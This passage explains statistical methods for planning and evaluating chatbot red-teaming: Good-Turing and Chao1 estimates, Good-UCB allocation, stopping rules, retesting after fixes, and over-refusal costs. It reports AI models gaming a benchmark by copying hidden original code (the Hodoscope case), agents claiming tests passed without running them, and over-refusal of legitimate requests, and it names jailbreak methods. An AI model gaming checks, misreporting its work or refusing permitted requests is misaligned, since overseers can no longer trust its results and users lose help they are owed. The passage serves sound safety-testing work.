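I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the idea while breaking German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War. It works by treating each of the 200 attempts as if it had come after the other 199. An attempt would then have been a discovery only if its kind appeared once, which is true of five attempts.

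The 2.5% is the chance that the next attempt finds a new kind of failure. That chance falls as the company finds more kinds, so it should expect at most 2.5 new kinds from another 100 attempts. The chance is higher if the company counts only successful attempts. If 40 of the 200 attempts succeeded, the chance that the next success is of a new kind is about 5/40, or 12.5%.

The estimate is rough with so little data. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2011), in *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice*, studied its accuracy, and a later version of their paper gives a limit that holds whatever the true probabilities are. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance is no higher than

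estimate + (1 + √2) × √(ln(4/δ)/n)

The limit is about 38% for 200 attempts at 95% confidence. Narrowing the margin to one percentage point would take about 255,000 attempts. The limit is a worst-case guarantee, and the usual error is much smaller. If two of the 12 kinds appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from zero to about 5.4%.

Better formulas reduce the error only a little. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, used a search algorithm to find a suitable estimator for each sample. These estimators' squared error was about 80% of Good-Turing's, which makes a typical error about a tenth smaller.

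A 2.5% chance of something new also leaves open how many kinds remain. There could be one that turns up in 2.5% of attempts or 250 that each turn up once in 10,000. Ecologists, who face the same problem when they count species, use the Chao1 estimate as a lower limit:

kinds found + (kinds seen once)² / (2 × kinds seen twice)

With 12 kinds of failure found, five seen once and two seen twice, the Chao1 estimate is about 18 in total, so at least six are probably missing. *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) counted a list of software vulnerability categories as complete only when the Good-Turing chance of finding a new one was below 5% and the Chao1 estimate of missing categories was below one. By that rule, the company should keep looking.

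### Good-UCB

Bubeck and colleagues used the Good-Turing estimate to decide where to search next. Their problem came from electricity grids, where an operator may have only minutes to find which of more than 100,000 possible faults could bring down the system. There are several methods for choosing faults to simulate, but each tends to produce the same few repeatedly. The operator has to decide which method to use next.

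Their algorithm, Good-UCB, first asks each source once. It then calculates an index for every source before each attempt and picks the highest:

indexᵢ = uᵢ/nᵢ + C √(ln(4t) / nᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the number of kinds that source i has found once and no other source has found, nᵢ is the number of attempts with that source, t is the total number of attempts so far, and C is a constant that the tester chooses. The first term is the Good-Turing estimate, and the second is an uncertainty bonus like the one in the UCB rule.

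The company can treat each policy category as a source. Suppose it groups the successes from its pilot as follows.

| Category | Successes in 100 | Kinds | Kinds seen once | Estimated chance of a new kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 30 | 4 | 1 | 1% |
| Harassment | 10 | 6 | 4 | 4% |
| Self-harm | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2% |
| Weapons | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The bonus is the same for all four categories after 100 attempts each, so Good-UCB picks harassment next. A rule that picks the category with the highest success rate would choose fraud, which now has the second-lowest chance of revealing anything new. Ziakas and colleagues' bandit and the one in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) share this limitation. Both favour the option with the highest average reward, so they would keep returning to a weakness they had already found.

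As with ordinary UCB, the results depend heavily on C. With C = 0.02, a value from one of the published simulations, harassment would keep its lead for a while. If attempts there found only kinds of failure that the company had already seen at least twice, the rule would switch to self-harm after 87 attempts. With C = 0.5, from another simulation, the bonus starts at about 14 percentage points and outweighs the differences between the estimates. Each category would get between about 210 and 300 of the next 1,000 attempts if the counts of kinds seen once stayed the same. The larger value is closer to equal testing, but it ensures that weapons is tested from the start, whereas with C = 0.02 it would get almost no attempts at first.

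In theory, Good-UCB can have a large advantage over equal testing. Bubeck and colleagues analysed sources that each draw from a large set of equally likely items, with no overlap between sources. Their example has seven sources, and the share of interesting items halves from each source to the next, starting at 51.2% and ending at 0.8%. Good-UCB would need half as many attempts as equal testing to reach the point where no source has more than 0.8% of its items both interesting and undiscovered. It also beat equal testing in a simulation where these assumptions did not hold, although an ideal rule given all the probabilities did clearly better.

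A poor choice does less harm here than when a team is collecting successes. If the company wastes 50 attempts on an exhausted category, it can still find the undiscovered kinds in other categories later. Under any rule that keeps testing every category, the company will eventually find every kind of failure its attackers can reach. Good-UCB therefore mainly saves time, and it saves little if the budget of attempts is very small or very large.

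No published work appears to test Good-UCB on a language model. Researchers have applied the Good-Turing estimate to related problems. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses it to analyse errors about facts that appear only once in training data, and *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts it to measure how much of a system's real use falls in situations with too little data. Neither paper involves attacking a model, so the case for using Good-UCB in red-teaming rests on theory and on simulations of simpler problems.

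### Where the assumptions fail

Good-Turing assumes that the attempts are independent draws from a source that doesn't change. Automated attackers often break this assumption. Suppose the 200 attempts were 40 attacks, each sent in five paraphrases that succeed or fail together. Every kind of failure found would appear at least five times, so none would appear exactly once, and the estimated chance of a new kind would be zero. The company should instead treat each of the 40 original attacks as one attempt and count the kinds of failure that only one attack produced.

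An attacker that learns during the test, as Tava's did, causes a similar problem, because a fall in new discoveries may mean only that the attacker has narrowed its search. The company can avoid this by keeping the attacker's settings constant within each round of testing and estimating each round separately. It also needs a new estimate after any update to the chatbot.

The Good-Turing estimate also depends on how the attacks are grouped. Greedy grouping put Jailbreak-R1's 79 successes in 78 groups, so 77 groups contain only one attack, which gives an estimate of 7.5% over 1,024 attempts. HDBSCAN put the same attacks in eight groups. It requires at least two attacks per group, so no group contains only one and the estimate is zero.

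The judge's false alarms push the estimate up, because a harmless response flagged by mistake often resembles no other flagged response and forms its own group. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, about two of the company's five one-off kinds could be false alarms. Someone should read all five before the company relies on the 2.5% estimate.

Even a perfect estimate covers only failures that the current attackers can reach. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) proves that repeated testing will eventually remove every weakness from a fixed, finite set if each remaining weakness always has some minimum chance of discovery. If there are 100 weaknesses and each has at least a 1% chance of discovery per round, the chance that any are left after 757 rounds is below 5%. The proof does not cover a weakness that the testers have no chance of finding,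 such as one that appears only in a language none of them uses.

Timm and colleagues show how many failures a search method can miss. They looked for jailbreaks that worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one dangerous domain. Their program found roughly ten times as many when experts guided how it combined attack techniques as when it combined them at random. A Good-Turing estimate based on the random search could have suggested that few remained undiscovered. Neither approach found any such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which is encouraging, but a different search method might still find some.

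### Using several unlike attackers

The obvious remedy is to use attackers that work differently. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes measuring union coverage, the share of goals on which at least one version of an attack succeeds. If two versions each succeed on 40% of goals, their union coverage could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. A result near 80% means they find different weaknesses, so both are worth keeping.

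*OpenRT* (2026), a collection of attack methods, found that varied attacks aren't always successful. Mousetrap, whose attacks vary little, succeeded 97.5% of the time against GPT-5.2, while the more varied TreeAttack succeeded 11% of the time. *OpenRT* recommends varied methods for discovering weaknesses and narrow ones for exploiting known weaknesses.

The overlap between two attackers' findings gives another estimate of how many kinds of failure have been missed. If one attacker finds 12 kinds, the other finds 10, and four appear in both lists, ecologists' capture-recapture method gives an estimated total of 12 × 10 / 4 = 30. The two have found 18 between them, so an estimated 12 are still unfound. The estimate will usually be too low, because both attackers tend to find the easy kinds.

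### Discovery curves

In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) plot how quickly an attacker succeeds. They tested AI agents on 176 versions of 44 harmful tasks, with up to ten attack strategies per version and up to ten turns per strategy. Their discovery curve shows the share of goals achieved within one strategy, within two, and so on up to ten, and they add these shares to get a single total. If two agents both fail on 60% of goals within ten strategies, an agent whose failures all come at the first strategy has a total of 6.0, while one whose failures all come at the tenth has a total of 0.6.

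These curves show how much effort an attacker needs, but they don't count kinds of failure. Testing on a goal stopped after its first success, so it would have missed a second weakness behind the same goal. Ten goals could also fail because of a single weakness. To track kinds of failure, the company could plot the number of distinct kinds found against the number of attempts. The slope at any point is roughly the chance that the next attempt finds a new kind, so when the curve flattens, this attacker is finding few new ones.

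### Open-ended testing, user reports and incidents

Every method so far starts from a list of goals or categories someone has written. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) classified safety benchmarks by how well people understood the risks they test. It put 170 in the best-understood group and only two in the group for risks nobody had anticipated.

A company can reserve part of its budget for testers who ignore the categories, since they may find failures that a narrow brief would exclude. The studies described here don't establish how large the reserve should be, so reserving 100 of the 1,000 attempts would be a judgement. The company should keep these attempts out of its category success rates and judge them by how many new kinds of failure they reveal.

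Real use also reveals unexpected failures. *TraceDance* (2026) collected more than 250,000 sessions with two AI agent systems, Claude Code and OpenClaw. It set aside 20,000, had a language model pick out possible problems, and grouped similar ones. People then checked the recurring problems and kept 28 families of behaviour. These include behaviours that a conventional content policy would be unlikely to list, such as claiming that a software test passed without running it and retrying a failed action without changing anything.

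The company can do the same with user complaints and a sample of its own logs. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD AI Incidents Monitor show what has gone wrong elsewhere. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) used both to find original sources. The company can use incident reports to add a category to the list but not to determine its success rate, because nobody knows how many similar failures went unreported.

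### Searching without a category list

Automated auditing agents can also look for unfamiliar problems. *AuditBench* (2026) plants an unwanted behaviour in a model and asks an agent to discover it without saying what it is. A vague answer such as "the model is biased" doesn't count. Because the answer is known, these tests are useful for comparing agents, but the agent is also told that there is something to find. The auditors in *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) conduct their own 60-turn investigations, but their search is less open-ended because they receive a description of the behaviour under study.

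A search with no such description found a real problem in 2026. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, compared how different AI models behaved on Commit0, a programming benchmark that removes code from a project and asks the model to rewrite it. Their tool summarises each action a model takes, such as running a command, and places similar actions near each other on a map. It then calculates, for each point on the map,

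difference = density of one model's actions − average density of the other models' actions

A person, rather than the tool, decides whether anything is wrong by reading examples from the areas where the difference is largest.

One cluster stood out for the model MiniMax-M2.5, which was copying the original code from the project's saved history, where the benchmark's designers had left it. After they removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models' scores fell by about 12 points each. The review took less than ten minutes.

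An automated judge with a list of known problems might have missed this. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar action from another benchmark, it classified the action as routine until they gave it a report describing the trick.

The case is a limited model for policy testing. The loophole let models cheat on a benchmark and did not involve harmful content, and researchers already knew the same trick from that other benchmark. It was also fairly common, so a reviewer reading MiniMax-M2.5's actions at random would have found an example after about six actions, compared with one action when using Hodoscope. Hodoscope helped more in two tests with known problems, where it cut the number of actions to read from 91 to four and from 29 to three.

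The company could use the method to compare its new chatbot with the previous version, or one group of customers with another, and read the kinds of conversation that are unusually common in one of them. The comparison would miss a failure that is equally common in both.

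## Combining the rules in one testing plan and revising it after fixes

A company preparing a release usually has several aims, so no single allocation rule will suit it. One workable plan is to divide the remaining 1,000 attempts into four parts, each with its own rule.

| | Fraud | Harassment | Self-harm | Weapons | No set category | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal floor | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – | 400 |
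| Severity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 | – | 300 |
| Measured success rate | 143 | 48 | 9 | 0 | – | 200 |
| Open-ended testing | – | – | – | – | 100 | 100 |
| New attempts | 243 | 148 | 109 | 400 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Including the pilot | 343 | 248 | 209 | 500 | 100 | 1,400 |

The sizes of the four parts are a matter of judgement. A company whose chatbot knows little chemistry might reasonably move 200 of the weapons attempts elsewhere.

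If none of the 400 new weapons attempts succeeds, the company will have 500 attempts without a violation, including the pilot's 100, and the upper limit on the weapons rate will fall from 3% to about 0.6%. An equal division of attempts would have lowered it to about 0.9%. These limits assume that the attempts are independent and that the judge catches nearly every violation.

The plan does worse than an equal division on two other measures. It should find about 90 violations, compared with 105 from an equal division and 300 from putting everything into fraud. The standard error of the average failure rate would be 0.82 percentage points, slightly higher than the 0.76 from an equal division. A company that doesn't much value the tighter weapons limit or the open-ended attempts should therefore divide its budget equally.

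The company should make the floor attempts first, then recalculate the 143, 48 and 9 from the updated success rates. It should also start the open-ended testing early, while it still has attempts left to follow up anything new it finds.

### When to stop

*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten model evaluations, distinguishes methods for getting the best result within a fixed budget from methods that continue testing until the result is precise enough. The company can combine the two by giving each part of the plan a maximum budget and a rule for stopping sooner.

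For weapons, the company can stop when it reaches the 0.6% limit, at 500 clean attempts. It should choose that number in advance, because each extension gives it another chance to pass by luck. If one attack succeeds, the company may be tempted to continue until the limit comes back down to 0.6%, which takes about 790 attempts in total. If the true rate were exactly 0.6%, the company would pass 5% of the time by stopping at 500 attempts, but about 12% of the time if it carried on through as many as four successes.

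*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals wide enough to stay valid whenever testing stops. These intervals are little help with rare failures, because the paper's formula still gives a margin of nearly eight percentage points after 500 attempts. It is simpler to treat any confirmed success in the weapons category as a failed test, fix the cause and start a new count on the repaired chatbot.

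For the other three categories, the company can stop when the interval is narrow enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing when the 97% interval around a score is narrower than a chosen width, or when more testing barely narrows it. In nine trials on ordinary benchmarks, each with about 2,000 planned responses, the tool would have saved 57% to 97% of the responses. Scores from the shortened tests differed from the full-test scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tool would have saved 59% to 84% of responses in trials where each answer was either right or wrong, the closest case to red-teaming.

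The company needs a different interval width for each category. Narrowing the fraud interval to five percentage points would take about 1,300 attempts, and narrowing it to ten would take about 320. With 343 attempts and an unchanged rate, the interval would run from about 25% to 35%, which is narrow enough to detect a fix that halves the rate. The self-harm interval would narrow from 0.6–7.0% to about 0.7–4.8%.

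A width rule can stop testing too early when the failure rate is very low, because an interval near zero can become narrow before any rare failure appears. The pilot's interval for weapons was 3.7 points wide, so a five-point rule would have ended weapons testing there. Pilditch's tool multiplies the width by five when the measured rate is below 1%. With that adjustment, the company would need about 380 clean attempts to meet the same rule. Pilditch also warns that the stopping decision may be invalid if the model changes during the test or if earlier results determine which items come next, so the rule doesn't suit an attacker that learns from earlier attempts.

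Open-ended testing can stop when it reveals few new kinds of failure. If the first 60 attempts reveal none, the chance that the next attempt will reveal one is probably below 5%, by the rule of three. The company could then give the remaining 40 attempts to a different tester.

Some parts of the plan may reach their maximum without meeting their rule. *Are We Testing Too Much?* lists three options for this situation: continue, abstain or ask for human review. Abstaining on weapons would mean reporting that the tests did not establish a rate below 0.6%.

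### What a fix does to the numbers

Suppose the company's engineers train the chatbot to refuse the pilot's 30 successful fraud attacks, then send the same attacks again, and all 30 fail. This is weaker evidence than it looks. An attack that works 60% of the time will fail on 40% of repeats even without a fix, so the engineers should also resend the attacks to the old version. The chatbot may also have memorised those 30 attacks. *AutoRed* (2025) reports a large safety gain on one of its own test sets after training, and attributes it to the test prompts being similar in style to the training prompts.

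Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, measured how far such a fix carries over to other attacks. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B to refuse attacks from the refinement algorithm PAIR, and another to refuse attacks from a model that had learned through trial and error, without seeing any known jailbreaks. They then attacked both copies with five published methods. The table gives the average harm score over two sets of requests, where a refusal scores 0 and a fully convincing and specific harmful answer scores 1.

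| Attack | Before the fix | Trained on PAIR attacks | Trained on learned attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| TAP (tree search) | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| AutoDAN (evolutionary search) | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| PAP (persuasion) | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Translation into rarer languages | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A company that retested the first copy with PAIR alone would have reported a 79% improvement, although persuasion attacks worked almost as well as before. After the fix, PAIR fell from the most harmful of the five attacks to the fourth, so a team following the old ranking would have concentrated on the attack that the fix had dealt with. Adding a filter can also change the ranking, as it did in *Budgeted Attack Scheduling*.

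### Repeated rounds of attack and repair

Attackers can also adapt to a repair. Hu and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama to refuse the successful attacks from Jailbreak-Zero, then attacked it again. They used two attackers, one fixed and one retrained after each repair on new results from the repaired model.

| | Fixed attacker, ASR | Retrained attacker, ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Before any repair | 21.1% | 48.4% |
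| After one repair | 17.5% | 42.1% |
| After two repairs | 13.7% | 39.4% |

The fixed attacker's success rate fell by about a third, but the retrained attacker's fell by less than a fifth. The retrained attacker also kept most of its variety, going from 321 topics per category to 306, while the fixed attacker went from 196 to 165. A company that retested with its old attacker would therefore have overestimated the improvement and underestimated the remaining risk.

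The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference comes from adaptation. The retrained attacker was much stronger to begin with, and the two attackers may not have faced identical repaired models. A third attacker, trained once at the start and not retrained, would have helped separate the effect of adaptation from that of initial strength.

In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) report a far larger improvement from a single repair. Their attacker builds each prompt from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic, and favours components that have worked before. The repair first corrects the reward model, which scores answers during training, because a reward model that rates harmful answers highly would teach the main model to give them. It then trains the main model using the corrected scores. The share of attempts that exposed a weakness fell from 63.5% to 4.3%.

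These figures aren't quite attack success rates, because the method also counts cases where only the reward model is fooled as failures. The second round drew on the same list of topics and tactics used to produce the training data, so the 4.3% is weak evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar attacks. The share of safe answers on HarmBench, a separate test, rose from 75% to 95%, which is some independent evidence of improvement. But the model was very small, with 1.7 billion parameters, and the attacks were all single messages.

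Liang and colleagues say the remaining failures often involved complex reasoning or ambiguous requests. They argue that removing these failures would sharply increase over-refusal (refusing legitimate requests). This is plausible, but they based it on reading the cases and did not try a second repair.

The same fix can also work very differently on different models. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) trained three models on the attacks it had found and then ran the attack again. The attack's success rate fell by 24 to 66 percentage points on Granite and 17 to 83 on Qwen. It fell by only 0 to 3 points on Llama, but attacks there needed two to four times as many queries as before. A best-of-k success rate can stay close to 100% even when the attacker needs many more tries, so the company should also report the number of tries.

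Over three rounds of CHASE, the attacker got past the model's refusals more often (51%, 62% and then 76% of the time), but the attacker's average harm score fell from 0.47 to 0.22 because the answers became less convincing and less specific. The model's average score against the five published attacks fell from 0.48 before training to 0.27, 0.16 and then 0.12.

The results from Amazon's competition are harder to interpret. Horal and colleagues' success rate fell from 27.83% in the first tournament to 12.29% in the last. More resistant defenders probably explain part of the drop, but the attackers had also changed their system, which started with four attack types and no planner and had seven types and a planner by the second tournament.

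### Retesting the repaired chatbot

Before fixing anything, the company should set aside some successful attacks that the engineers never see. It should hold back whole kinds of failure and at least one complete attack method, because a random selection would put near-copies of the same attack in both the hidden set and the set the engineers work from.

After the repair, the company should run a new pilot of 100 attempts in every category, including those it didn't try to fix, and retrain its automated attacker against the repaired chatbot. It can measure the results of the old and retrained attackers separately. The old attacker's results show whether the repair stopped the attacks the company already knew about, while the retrained attacker's results are a better guide to what a persistent attacker could do next.

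Results from before a fix need heavy discounting. Suppose fraud attacks succeeded in 103 of 343 attempts before the fix and in 5 of 100 afterwards. Pooling all the attempts gives a success rate of 24%, which describes neither version of the model. If the old 30% rate is given the weight of only five attempts, the estimate is 6.2%.

Retraining also invalidates the 0.6% limit for weapons, because the 500 clean attempts were made on the old model. With 100 clean attempts on the new model, the limit is 3%. If the company instead adds a filter that can only block replies and leaves the chatbot otherwise unchanged, any attempt that was clean without the filter would also be clean with it, so the 0.6% limit still applies to the same population of attacks. This gives the company a reason to prefer a filter for a late fix.

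Some fixes have effects too small to confirm on this budget. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the fraud rate from 30% to 15%, the company needs about 120 attempts on each version. For a fall in the self-harm rate from 2% to 1%, it needs about 2,300 on each.

The company must also retest every configuration it sells. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had got worse in some discussions of suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on its consumer website. A business that uses the model with its own system prompt wouldn't automatically get that fix.

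### The cost of over-refusal

A chatbot that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so the company also has to test the chatbot on legitimate requests from the same category to find out whether a fix has made it safer or just less willing to answer.

One way is to pair each attack with a harmless counterpart. *FORTRESS* (2025) does this for national security and public safety. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), which adapts such tests to Korea, describes the counterpart as a prompt with similar keywords or topics but clearly innocent intent. Among the models in *FORTRESS*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score, 14.1, but a high over-refusal score of 21.8. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused less often and had a risk score of 66.3. In the company's fraud category, a request to write a scam message might be paired with a customer's question about how to recognise one.

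*RefusalBench* (2026) measures refusals of legitimate biology requests and adds 15 prompts that a model should refuse, so that a model can't score well by answering everything. The expected refusal rate on these is at least 95%, which means refusing all 15.

Ordinary harmless questions are a poor test of over-refusal. The CHASE model trained on learned attacks refused none of 100 everyday requests, but it answered only 44.4% of 250 safe requests that resembled harmful ones. It answered 96% of those about public figures and 8% of those set in games or fiction. Markasserithodi and colleagues link the low rate for games and fiction to the training attacks, which often used fictional settings. They gave this breakdown only for the repaired model, so it is unclear how many of these refusals the repair caused.

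*UpSafe°C* (2025) compares results before and after ordinary safety training, which raised full refusals of harmless requests from 26.2% to 39.9% on one difficult test and from 2.9% to 12.2% on another. The paper counts partial refusals separately because a reply may decline a harmful reading of a question and still answer the harmless one.

Including harmless requests in the training data limits the rise in wrongful refusals. In ARES, they rose from 7% to 10% with this data and to 19% without it. Leaving the data out raised the share of safe answers on one test of harmful requests only from 97% to 99%. Commercial models show the same trade-off within a single category. Anthropic reports that on cybersecurity requests in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

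The harm from over-refusal depends on exposure. Suppose a fix cuts the fraud success rate from 30% to 5% but raises refusals of legitimate questions about fraud from 4% to 20%. With 1,000 fraud attempts and 50,000 legitimate questions a month, it prevents 250 violations and refuses 8,000 more legitimate questions, or 32 for each violation prevented. Many companies would reject that trade-off to prevent fraudulent emails, especially if the people refused were trying to find out whether they were being scammed, but most would accept it for weapons.
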